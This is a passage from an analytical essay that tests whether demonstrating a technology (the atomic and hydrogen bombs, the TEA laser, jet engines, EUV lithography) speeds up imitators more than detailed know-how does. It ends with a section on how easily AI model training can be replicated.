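The interned physicists doubted the news until nine o'clock, when they all listened to the official announcement on the BBC and were stunned to realise it was genuine. Stalin had distrusted his spies' reports for much longer, but those were forecasts from secret sources, while the announcement was a government's account of what it had just done.

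The physicists began almost at once to discuss how the Americans had done it. Harteck suggested that they had separated the uranium with an enormous number of small machines, and Heisenberg agreed because the project had apparently employed 180,000 people. The Americans had in fact used this method, among others. Karl Wirtz bet on a different method, and the Americans had built a plant for that one too.

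They also discussed why Germany had not tried. Heisenberg said they would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, admired the Americans for risking so many millions. If Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, he said, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off. A scientist in that position has a strong reason not to propose a project he thinks will probably fail, but much of that reason disappears once someone else has shown that it can be done.

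### From tonnes to kilograms

At dinner Heisenberg could not say within a factor of a hundred how much material a bomb needed. Hahn was puzzled, because Heisenberg had once told him tens of kilograms and was now talking about tonnes. Late that night, alone with Hahn, Heisenberg admitted that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could get the pure material. He then quickly estimated that it would take about a tonne.

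*Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) explains that Heisenberg's method and arithmetic were both wrong. His own assumptions would have given more than ten tonnes, which was too heavy for any bomber of the war. The news that an aeroplane had just dropped a real bomb gave him a way to catch that sort of mistake.

In his lecture on 14 August, Heisenberg put the critical mass on the order of ten kilograms, about a hundredth of the estimate he had given Hahn. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1992, calls the new figure reasonably close to the correct answer.

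Charles Frank, an adviser to British scientific intelligence, remembered an even larger change, from a few tonnes to a few kilograms, and thought that Heisenberg had given the lecture the day after the news. Thomas Powers quotes Frank's letter in a 2001 exchange in The New York Review of Books. Frank wrote it decades after the lecture, so Bernstein's date is probably more reliable. Frank also remembered that the style of the lecture implied that the result was "new to him and to his audience". He assumed that Heisenberg knew the necessary theory from his work on reactors. If so, Heisenberg needed only days because he had spent years on a closely related problem.

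Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, had made the same calculation in the spring of 1940, apparently in a few days, before anyone had demonstrated a bomb. Their answer was far too small, but it helped to convince first the British and then the Americans that a bomb was worth attempting. Capable physicists could therefore do this work without a demonstration if they thought it was worth doing. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that the German physicists were more than able to produce something similar, but that nobody volunteered and nobody asked them to.

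### Did Heisenberg already know?

Bernstein thinks Heisenberg never made a serious estimate during the war. The main evidence is Heisenberg's own admission to Hahn, and the lecture is consistent with it. But Bernstein himself reported in 1992 that German Army Ordnance had been using a working figure of about a hundred kilograms, so he thought somebody on the project must have made the calculation. By 2001 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone there had done it correctly.

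Powers, a journalist and the author of *Heisenberg's War* (1993), thinks that Heisenberg had roughly the right number early in the war and exaggerated the difficulty to keep the bomb from Hitler. HistoryNet quotes the book's boldest version of this, that Heisenberg did not simply let the project die but "killed it". In an October 2000 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Powers gave his evidence about the number:

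- Hahn's remark at Farm Hall that Heisenberg used to speak of tens of kilograms.
- The physicist Manfred von Ardenne's recollection that Hahn had told him in 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms.
- Heisenberg's answer to a question in June 1942, when he compared the core of a bomb to a pineapple or a football.

He also cited a message that a refugee physicist carried to the United States in April 1941, which said that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as possible.

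The message is good evidence of what one colleague believed about Heisenberg's motives, but it doesn't show what Heisenberg had calculated. Hahn's remark is stronger evidence, since he made it on the night itself and Heisenberg did not deny it. The later conversation is harder for Powers to explain. If Heisenberg was still pretending, he was pretending to Hahn in private, and he had less need to mislead Hahn than almost anyone else at Farm Hall. Hahn told another internee that same evening that he thanked God on his knees that they had not made a bomb.

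The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, who was arguing with Powers in the same exchange, thought Heisenberg had made the calculation in 1940 and got it badly wrong. On this view, Heisenberg believed a uranium bomb would take tonnes of material, so he did not push for one. Frank's letter partly supports Rose, because Frank thought Heisenberg had presented the crude method at Farm Hall as the one he had used for a conference in 1940. But Rose's view is hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's statement that he had never done the calculation.

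Perhaps Heisenberg had heard or guessed a figure in the tens of kilograms but had never done a calculation he trusted. That would explain why he gave Hahn one number in 1940 and another in 1945, and why he told Hahn that they did not know the order of magnitude. This explanation is a guess, but it does not require a long deception or complete ignorance of the problem. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, once described Heisenberg's ignorance as a "temporary confusion", according to Popp and his co-authors, who disagree with him.

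The surviving evidence probably won't settle the matter. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), the British reused the disks after transcribing them, kept only the parts they thought important, and preserved most of those only in English translation. They were most interested in what the Germans knew about building a bomb, so the transcripts are fuller on this than on most other subjects. In *War on Heisenberg* (1993), Perutz thought the newly public transcripts had finally shown whether the Germans were unwilling or unable to build one. Powers and Rose then drew opposite conclusions from them.

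### What the dispute means for Wiener's claim

If Bernstein is right, Farm Hall is excellent evidence that a demonstration makes people start working on a problem. For more than five years, Heisenberg left a calculation well within his ability undone because he thought the material was unobtainable. Eight days after learning that someone had obtained it, he presented the answer. This closely matches the change of attitude that Wiener described.

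Rose's account would support the second part of the claim, that a demonstration shortens a search already under way. In that account, Heisenberg had no reason to question his wrong answer until the news of Hiroshima gave him reason to look for the mistake.

On Powers's account, the news taught Heisenberg almost no physics, because he already had the number and only stopped hiding it. If so, we can't use the eight days to judge how quickly a demonstration helps anyone learn. But Powers also believes that Heisenberg stopped the German project by persuading officials that a bomb was too big, too expensive and too uncertain. If he did, the government's belief about whether it could have a bomb in time was decisive after all, though the belief that mattered was that of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, rather than Heisenberg's.

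None of these accounts can show the third and strongest part of the claim, that knowing a bomb was possible was more valuable than knowing how to build one. To test that, someone would have had to give a similar group the American plans without telling them that the bomb had worked.

### The other things they learned

By the end of the first evening, the internees had also heard the project's cost, the size of its workforce and the power of the explosion. Even while he was still sceptical, Heisenberg had inferred from the cost that the Americans must have spent the money on separating isotopes. This was direction knowledge, and the internees spent most of the next morning searching newspapers for more. The US Army released the Smyth Report shortly before the lecture, so the press may have carried some of its contents too.

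They had also picked up hints before Hiroshima. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientist who had questioned them in Germany, knew little about the American project, a precaution against his giving anything away. But Weizsäcker had noticed that his captors were more interested in isotope separation than in other subjects, and now took this as a clue. Hahn recalled that British and American journals had published nothing on fission since January 1940, the same kind of silence that had alarmed Flerov. These hints had not persuaded the Germans that a bomb was near, but they became much more informative once the Germans knew that one existed.

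Some of the physicists' new inferences were wrong. Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not control atomic energy, and concluded that they had no working reactor and would value German help. In fact, American reactors had been producing plutonium since the previous December, and the Americans used some of it in the bomb they dropped on Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima.

### How far the calculation was from a bomb

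Heisenberg had worked out roughly how much material a bomb needed, but he had no way to produce any of it. Popp and his co-authors put the cost of the American uranium plants at about 1.2 billion dollars, while the whole German nuclear project had a budget of roughly ten million marks. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war, for economic and technical reasons. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a determined programme had started by the middle of 1940. Harteck said much the same at Farm Hall when he heard the American figures, arguing that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workmen on such a project. So even a demonstration in 1942 that a bomb was possible might not have led to a German one.

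The internees disagreed about how much the news would help the Soviet Union. Heisenberg told Hahn that Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau could build a bomb too, because there was not much to it once one knew about fission, apart from separating the isotopes. Hahn replied that the Americans and British were vastly superior at separating isotopes. In another room, Wirtz and Weizsäcker agreed that the Russians would not succeed in under ten years. The Soviet Union took four years, with the help of spies none of the internees knew about.

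## The hydrogen bomb and the four countries that followed

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion and needs a fission bomb to set it off. The United States exploded the first one on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific, and American newspapers reported it within a week. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France later built their own. The Soviet Union took three years and France nearly sixteen. All four governments learned from the same explosion that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so that knowledge can't explain why France took five times as long as the Soviet Union.

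The hydrogen bomb is in one respect a better test of Wiener's claim than the atomic bomb, because experts had good reasons to doubt that it would work. President Truman committed the United States to trying to build one in January 1950. Within months, calculations at Los Alamos showed that the approach its physicists had favoured since the war would fail, and they found a better one only in early 1951. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, quote a secret history of the project that Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952. Bethe thought the results of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. A Soviet physicist with the same results would have been just as pessimistic, so he should have learned a great deal from the explosion at Eniwetok, which showed that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

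### Two ways to count the lag

The table gives each country's first test of a hydrogen bomb with a yield of more than a megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT). It also gives the lag before that test, in calendar months, from two starting points.

| Country | First fission test | First megaton hydrogen bomb | Time since the American test of November 1952 | Time since its own first fission test |
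|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3 years | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 15 years 9 months | 8 years 6 months |

China took almost as long as France to test a hydrogen bomb if we count from the American test, but it was the fastest of the four if we count from each country's own first fission bomb. The second count is fairer to China and France, which could not have set off a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s because they had no fission bomb to trigger it. But it understates how long China worked on the hydrogen bomb, because Chinese theorists began studying it around the end of 1960, nearly four years before their country's first fission test.

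The Soviet figure depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and announced that it had a hydrogen bomb. Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analysed the debris, said it was not a true hydrogen bomb. The American device of 1952 was the size of a house, so it was not a usable weapon. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could drop on 1 March 1954, according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*. The Soviet Union dropped one from an aircraft in November 1955, so the lag for a usable bomb was only twenty months.

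Britain's date also needs caution, because none of its tests in the spring of 1957 reached a megaton, although newspapers hailed them as hydrogen bombs.

### The proposal to postpone the American test

Some of the American government's advisers tried to prevent the demonstration because it would help Moscow. In April 1952 the State Department appointed five consultants on disarmament, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Another member, Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, pressed hardest for a postponement.

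The panel argued that a successful test would make the Soviet Union work harder on its own bomb, because it would prove that such a bomb was technically possible and give the Soviet government an urgent need to match the Americans. In the terms of the earlier model, the test would raise both p and V. The panel also expected the fallout to give Soviet scientists clues about the design, which would raise r. Bush knew how much debris could reveal, because he had headed the group that reviewed the American analysis of the first Soviet atomic test. He later testified that the analysis had yielded considerable evidence about the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it.

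The panel wanted the United States to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb, instead of testing one itself. Such an agreement would need no inspectors on Soviet soil, because each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. The panel thought the United States could safely wait, since it was well ahead in atomic bombs. The United States also had more to lose if both sides acquired hydrogen bombs, because it and its allies had more large targets than the Soviet bloc.

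Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, made the main case against the panel. He had attended its meeting on 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Nitze expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted the United States could always detect violations from a distance, and he was sure the Soviets would never accept inspectors. He also hoped an American lead in both kinds of bomb might frighten them into a disarmament agreement.

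Nitze's first objection assumed that the Soviets could catch up without testing. That possibility looks less dangerous in hindsight than he feared. A test ban would not have stopped laboratory research, and in 1952 the Americans had an approach they expected to work, while the Soviets were still building a different and weaker bomb. Many years later, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States would have had time to match the Soviet Union even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet fusion test. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, accepted this on technical grounds in The New York Review of Books in 1982, but he thought that no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to get the hydrogen bomb first.

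The panel submitted its report around early September 1952. In October the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed its proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council. Lovett suggested destroying the papers. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that the panel found no support in Washington, where most advisers now wanted the bomb. Bundy says that nobody asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose. He also warns that Stalin might well have refused a ban, so it is impossible to know whether the Americans gave up a real opportunity.

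Bethe wanted a delay for a different reason. The test was due three days before the presidential election, and on 9 September he wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for about two more weeks. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, reprints much of the letter. Bethe feared that politicians would use the test in the campaign and that the public would come to believe the bomb had made America invincible. He also doubted that the Commission could keep the test secret, because fallout, earth tremors or people watching from another atoll might reveal it. Truman would have liked a short delay too, but the Commission's advisers told him even a brief one would be too wasteful.

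The Commission went ahead on schedule and tried to impose a news blackout, which lasted six days. If it had held, it might have kept secret even the fact that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which Wiener thought was the secret worth keeping. During those six days, a huge earthquake struck off the Kamchatka peninsula, and a Canadian government scientist told a reporter it was not impossible that a hydrogen bomb had caused it. The first press report appeared on 7 November, followed by eyewitness accounts from servicemen's letters.

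### What the Soviet Union had already begun

The American test could speed up the Soviet hydrogen bomb project but could not have started it, because Soviet scientists had been working on one for years. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces Soviet interest back to the autumn of 1945. That October, The Times of London reported a physicist's claim that a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan could now be made. Beria sent an envoy to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr replied that he believed a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". The Soviet leaders did not ignore the reports, but his answer strengthened their view that they should build an atomic bomb first.

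A small group under Zeldovich began theoretical work in June 1946. The larger effort started with papers that Fuchs handed over in March 1948, which Stalin, Molotov and Beria read as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On 10 June 1948 the government ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and gave the physicist Igor Tamm's institute forty-eight hours to set up a second theoretical group. The decree was so detailed that it included an instruction to find a separate room for one of the group's members, Andrei Sakharov.

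The papers described the American approach that Los Alamos abandoned two years later. Bethe hoped that the Soviets had followed it and wasted their effort. Some did spend years on it, but Sakharov soon thought of a different design, which became the basis of the bomb tested in August 1953. Much as with Perón's announcement, the papers had started successful research even though the approach they described did not work.

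Soviet secrecy also hindered Soviet physicists. In March 1949 Khariton asked permission for Tamm to see measurements that intelligence officers had obtained. Beria's officials refused to show the documents to "extra" people but agreed to pass on the numbers without saying where they came from. Tamm received them on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar data.

By November 1952, the Soviet government had been funding this work for more than four years without having seen a hydrogen bomb explode. It had started without that proof, but it could still learn from the test that its scientists were working on the wrong design.

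### Did the fallout reveal the idea?

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may have got this information from the debris of the American test. A large explosion scatters radioactive debris around the world, and a good laboratory can learn something about the bomb from it. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in June 1946, almost five years before its physicists found the approach that worked, so he could not have passed on the whole idea. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the discovery had come about through a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Yet the Soviet Union had its own bomb three years after the American test. In 1987 Bethe told Hirsch that he would have expected the Soviets to need about that long if they had started from the debris.

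The best evidence that debris can reveal so much comes from Britain. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris from the Soviet test in November 1955, some of which the Americans had given them. This is one man's memory of a conversation almost thirty years earlier. Bethe also thought the British had then needed about three years, but they held their own test only two years after the Soviet one.

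There is no evidence of this kind for the Soviet Union. Bethe admitted that he could not prove his suggestion, and Hirsch and Mathews say only that the information was there for the Soviets to use. Soviet participants have denied learning anything useful from the 1952 debris. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping it contained traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

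Weapons scientists have a motive for denying that they copied, but the dates support Sakharov's account. According to Goncharov, Sakharov mentioned the basic idea of the successful bomb in a report of January 1949, two years before the American breakthrough. He did not return to it for five years. This delay is hard to reconcile with the fallout theory, because if Soviet chemists had recognised the idea in the debris in the winter of 1952, Sakharov would probably have taken it up long before 1954. His early report also weakens the argument from coincidence. The idea was evidently less accidental than Bethe thought, since Sakharov had it independently, though he failed to see how important it was.

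The American test of 1 March 1954 is a more plausible influence, though not as the source of the idea. It produced 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers had predicted and almost forty times the yield of the Soviet bomb of 1953. The Commission called it a routine atomic test, but other officials spoke openly of their astonishment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, has published an old account in which the Secretary of Defense calls the explosion "unbelievable" and a congressman says it was so far beyond expectations that one might call it out of control.

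Zeldovich and Sakharov had sent Khariton a note about the new approach in January 1954, so they did not get the idea from the American explosion in March. The explosion may still have helped them win the argument about priorities. The Soviet government had a working bomb that its designers could have kept improving, and the size of the American explosion was a strong reason to work on something better instead. York thought the 1952 test had already had much of this effect. In a passage that Hirsch and Mathews quote, he calls it very probable that without that test the Soviets would have built their bomb "very much later".

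York's explanation does not depend on debris. Even a follower that has already succeeded in a smaller way can learn from a demonstration that a better result is possible. The American tests therefore probably shortened the Soviet search, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Why the four took such different times

Much of the spread comes from when each government decided it wanted a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government ordered its feasibility study in June 1948, more than four years before the American test. The British Cabinet decided in July 1954, and Britain succeeded three years and four months later. France wanted a usable force of fission bombs first, and President de Gaulle began to press hard for a hydrogen bomb only in about 1966. France took less than three years from then. That figure understates the time France needed, because French physicists had already been thinking about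 the problem for some time, but it suggests that France was not seriously trying for much of the sixteen years.

The hydrogen bomb also needed material that took years to produce. China had a plant that could make weapons-grade uranium in time for its first fission test in 1964. France built its first bombs with plutonium, and its own uranium plant did not reach weapons grade until 1967, the year before its hydrogen bomb. Building the factories and a fission bomb accounts for most of both countries' long wait after 1952, when neither had yet decided to build an atomic bomb.

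Computing seems to explain less. The calculations were enormous for the time, and Bethe excused some of the early American mistakes on the ground that nobody had adequate machines in 1946. In the mid-1960s the US government held up the sale of large American computers for the French weapons programme, which probably slowed France down. But China had even worse access to computers. In the autumn of 1965 a group of its theorists led by Yu Min had to travel to Shanghai to get enough computer time, and they found the approach that worked while they were there.

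China's success is the hardest to explain. China was poorer than France, tested its first fission bomb four and a half years later, and lost Soviet help in 1960, yet it exploded a hydrogen bomb fourteen months before France did. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he could not explain this. He was thinking mainly about fallout, and he noted that the French had collected it less well than the Americans and had received no American samples. China's early start probably mattered more, since its theorists worked on the hydrogen bomb while their colleagues were finishing the fission bomb. The theorists were also very able, and perhaps lucky. A talented group can take months or years to find the one good idea it needs, and four countries are too few to separate skill from luck.

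According to French participants, a senior British weapons scientist told them in the autumn of 1967 which of the ideas they were already discussing was right. France tested its bomb less than a year later. If the account is correct, the British gave France direction knowledge and hardly any method knowledge, and this was enough for a team that already had the material, the people and several candidate ideas. French physicists had known for fifteen years that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they had still not known which idea to choose.

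### What the same knowledge was worth

The comparison shows that knowing a hydrogen bomb was feasible was not sufficient to build one, and it rules out Wiener's forecast that any country would need only a few years. Britain and the Soviet Union did need only a few years, but China and France needed roughly fifteen. They spent most of that time acquiring things that no announcement could give them, or giving priority to other weapons.

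We can't tell from the four followers whether knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible helped, because all of them knew it before they succeeded. The United States, which had to manage without that knowledge, took seven years and four months to get from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb. That is longer than the Soviet Union, Britain or China took, but shorter than France. This pattern is consistent with the demonstration having helped, but later programmes' faster computers, additional published physics and, in Britain's case, debris from a Soviet test could also explain it. The Soviet interval is the closest to the American one, and for more than half of it Soviet physicists had not seen anyone succeed either.

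## Machines known to work that were still hard to copy

French physicists knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible for fifteen years before France had one, but for much of that time the government was not seriously trying to build it. Better evidence against Wiener would be a case where people knew a machine worked, badly wanted one, had its published details and still could not build it. There are several, including a laser that a university department could afford and the jet engine, which China spent decades trying to copy.

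### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work above about half that pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how other laboratories learned to build the device, known as the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. Three separate checks, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, found no others. He interviewed the builders at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

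The laser made a good test because everyone could agree on what counted as success. It was also small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory except the Canadian one had learned from people with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one failed.

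One reason was that the successful builders did not know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, leaving the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A physicist who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which defeated at least one group. But another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

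Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove that you had done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. We therefore can't tell from the study how much completely frank instructions would have achieved. Collins also acknowledged that he had probably chosen a field that suited his argument unusually well, since it was new and experimental and few physicists had learned the necessary skills as students.

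The laser's history partly supports Wiener, too. The inventors went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and their success surprised most people in the field. Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. They could learn little more from it than that the laser worked, yet eighteen months later seven laboratories had built one or were building one.

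But knowing that such a laser could work did not always keep people going. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run or explain why it failed. The group had no idea what else to try and gave up.

### Jet engines

A physicist who couldn't get his laser to work could usually visit someone whose laser worked, but a government copying a rival's weapons can rarely get that kind of help. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this obstacle matters far more than it did a century ago. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships were British-made. Japan bought foreign ships, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

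Since then weapons have become much more complex. By Gilli and Gilli's count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each additional part can interfere with the others. In a modern jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in one dimension can matter. An imitator therefore needs a very advanced industry before it can use foreign designs. Experienced teams hold much of the remaining knowledge, which a spy cannot copy from a computer.

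They test the argument by comparing Germany, which quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship before the First World War, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the two machines are too different to compare. The *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of the design first, whereas stealth required new research. It suggests precision-guided weapons as a closer modern equivalent, which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. If so, some modern weapons are still fairly easy to copy, and the age of a technology matters less than how much new skill it requires.

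China's experience with engines is stronger evidence, because in one case it had permission to copy. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. According to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, whose evidence runs to about 2022, production was expected to start in about ten years. The line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013, even with tooling and manufacturing support from Rolls-Royce. China had the machines and knowledge of feasibility, direction and method, yet it took more than three times as long as expected.

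Russia later gave China a licence to build the Su-27 fighter, and supplied whole assembly lines and engineers to work in the Chinese factories. China also tried espionage. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, targeted experts at Western aerospace companies to get manufacturing data and to have them talk to Chinese engineers. He evidently understood that the documents would not be enough. Holderness and colleagues conclude that China had not turned the stolen information into a successful engine industry. They quote David Markov, an American defence analyst, who thought many Chinese engineers and managers lacked the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work. Chinese firms also still had to import the most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany and Japan.

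The length of the lag depends on what counts as a comparable engine. China could make engines that flew, but they lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. Reliability is essential in jet engines. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

Lack of skill was probably not the only cause of the delay. Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, which disrupted outside help. Chinese analysts wrote in 2017 that China had fallen behind because its policy was to copy finished engines instead of gradually building up its own technical knowledge.

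### Lithography machines

Chip makers use extreme-ultraviolet lithography to print the finest patterns on their most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. Its customers have used them in commercial production since 2019, so any competent rival knows they work. ASML depends on specialised suppliers, above all the German firm Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China.

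In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team in Shenzhen, helped by former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip, and the team was struggling to obtain good enough optics. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Either date would be roughly a decade after the first commercial chips made with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

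ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to those commercial chips. If the Chinese team needs only three to five years for a similar step, Wiener's supporters could reasonably say that knowing the process would work saved it time. But the engineers who changed employers would explain the saving at least as well. China has also often missed its targets for difficult machines, as it did with the Spey.

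### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

If skill exists only in people, a country can lose it when they retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if the nuclear powers stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". The physics would still be in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

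Their evidence comes partly from interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, described in the version in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s the designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, yet they insisted they still relied on judgement. They said a newcomer took about five years to become useful, and one estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

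Many of these witnesses had reason to exaggerate the role of judgement, because they opposed a nuclear test ban and their jobs depended on the work. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that even the few weapons scientists who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement played a role.

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain and the Soviet Union both began by trying to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, though several British scientists had worked on it. Iraq had a well-funded programme and bought much of its equipment abroad, but it had still not built a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, and a shortage of skilled people was one of its main weaknesses. These comparisons are not decisive, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi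 acknowledge that the record does not show how long the design alone would have taken.

MacKenzie and Spinardi, who made the uninvention argument, also give the best reply to it. Watching someone ride a bicycle does not teach a child to ride, they write, but it does show that riding is possible, so the child is less likely to conclude from a few falls that it can't be done. They think earlier bombs had the same effect on later builders. Britain's 1952 test encouraged the French by suggesting that a bomb was easier to build than they had assumed, and China's 1964 test showed other developing countries that the bomb was not only for highly industrialised ones. Even though the skill may disappear within a generation, people are unlikely to stop believing that nuclear weapons work, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this belief alone makes reinvention more likely.

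Later builders had an easier task than the wartime United States because they could concentrate on a route that had already worked. They still took longer because most of them had much less money and industry.

### When doubt is the obstacle

A demonstration is decisive for a follower held back mainly by doubt, but it matters much less to one that lacks skill, suppliers or machinery. On Bernstein's reading of Farm Hall, doubt was Heisenberg's main obstacle until he heard about Hiroshima. The Chinese engine makers lacked the means. They knew before the project began that jet engines worked, so they would have learned nothing on that point from another successful Western engine.

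The wait of a little over thirty years for the Spey corresponds to an r of about 0.03 in the earlier model of a rival's decision. Since p was already 1, only a higher r, from experienced staff or better machine tools, could have shortened it.

Even then, certainty can keep a slow project alive. Suppose that work costs 8 a year, as before, and that r is 0.03. A government that is certain of eventual success will continue as long as the prize is worth more than 8 / 0.03, or about 267. If a government instead begins at p = 0.5 and works for twenty years without success, its belief falls to about 0.35, and it will continue only if the prize is worth more than about 750. Knowing that good engines were possible may have helped China persist with them. But every country knows that, so it can't explain why only a handful make good engines.

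A follower's behaviour is some indication of what is holding it back. If it is capable but has not tried, it may doubt that the thing can be done, or the reason may be cost or other priorities. If it has spent heavily for years on something that everyone knows is possible, it almost certainly lacks something other than that knowledge.

### Where AI training falls

A trained AI model is a set of files, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it, even if they could not have trained it. Many people use open-weight models this way. By contrast, someone who steals the drawings for a jet engine still has to manufacture it. AI training code can also be copied perfectly, and developers can test many ideas cheaply on small models before paying to train a large one.

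People who know how to train models also move easily between companies, and skill usually moves with them. Collins traced twelve transfers of knowledge between laser laboratories, and four involved someone moving for a long period. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, so Anthropic began with people who had already trained large models. Rolls-Royce's Chinese licensees, by contrast, had to develop most of their experience from scratch.

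Software can be hard to reproduce. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of scarce chips. It therefore does not fit an argument by two scholars whom Gilli and Gilli quote, that rivals can imitate computer and software capabilities quickly because these need little capital and no huge industry. Gilli and Gilli also blame software engineering for most of the delays in advanced weapons. The F-35 fighter has 5.6 million lines of code, and a small mistake can ground the aircraft.

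Large training runs also need practised teams. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An inexperienced team could easily lose weeks to such failures, but Meta's software handled all but three without significant manual work. Once people understand a tacit skill well enough to automate it, it can become method knowledge, which is much easier to copy or buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the same process in nuclear engineering, where later programmes could buy computers and equipment that the first one had to do without or build for itself.

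A shortage of compute, the processing power that training requires, is harder to overcome. New employees cannot bring compute with them, and the best chips come from factories that depend on ASML's machines. Lack of compute was also the main barrier for laboratories that wanted to copy GPT-3.

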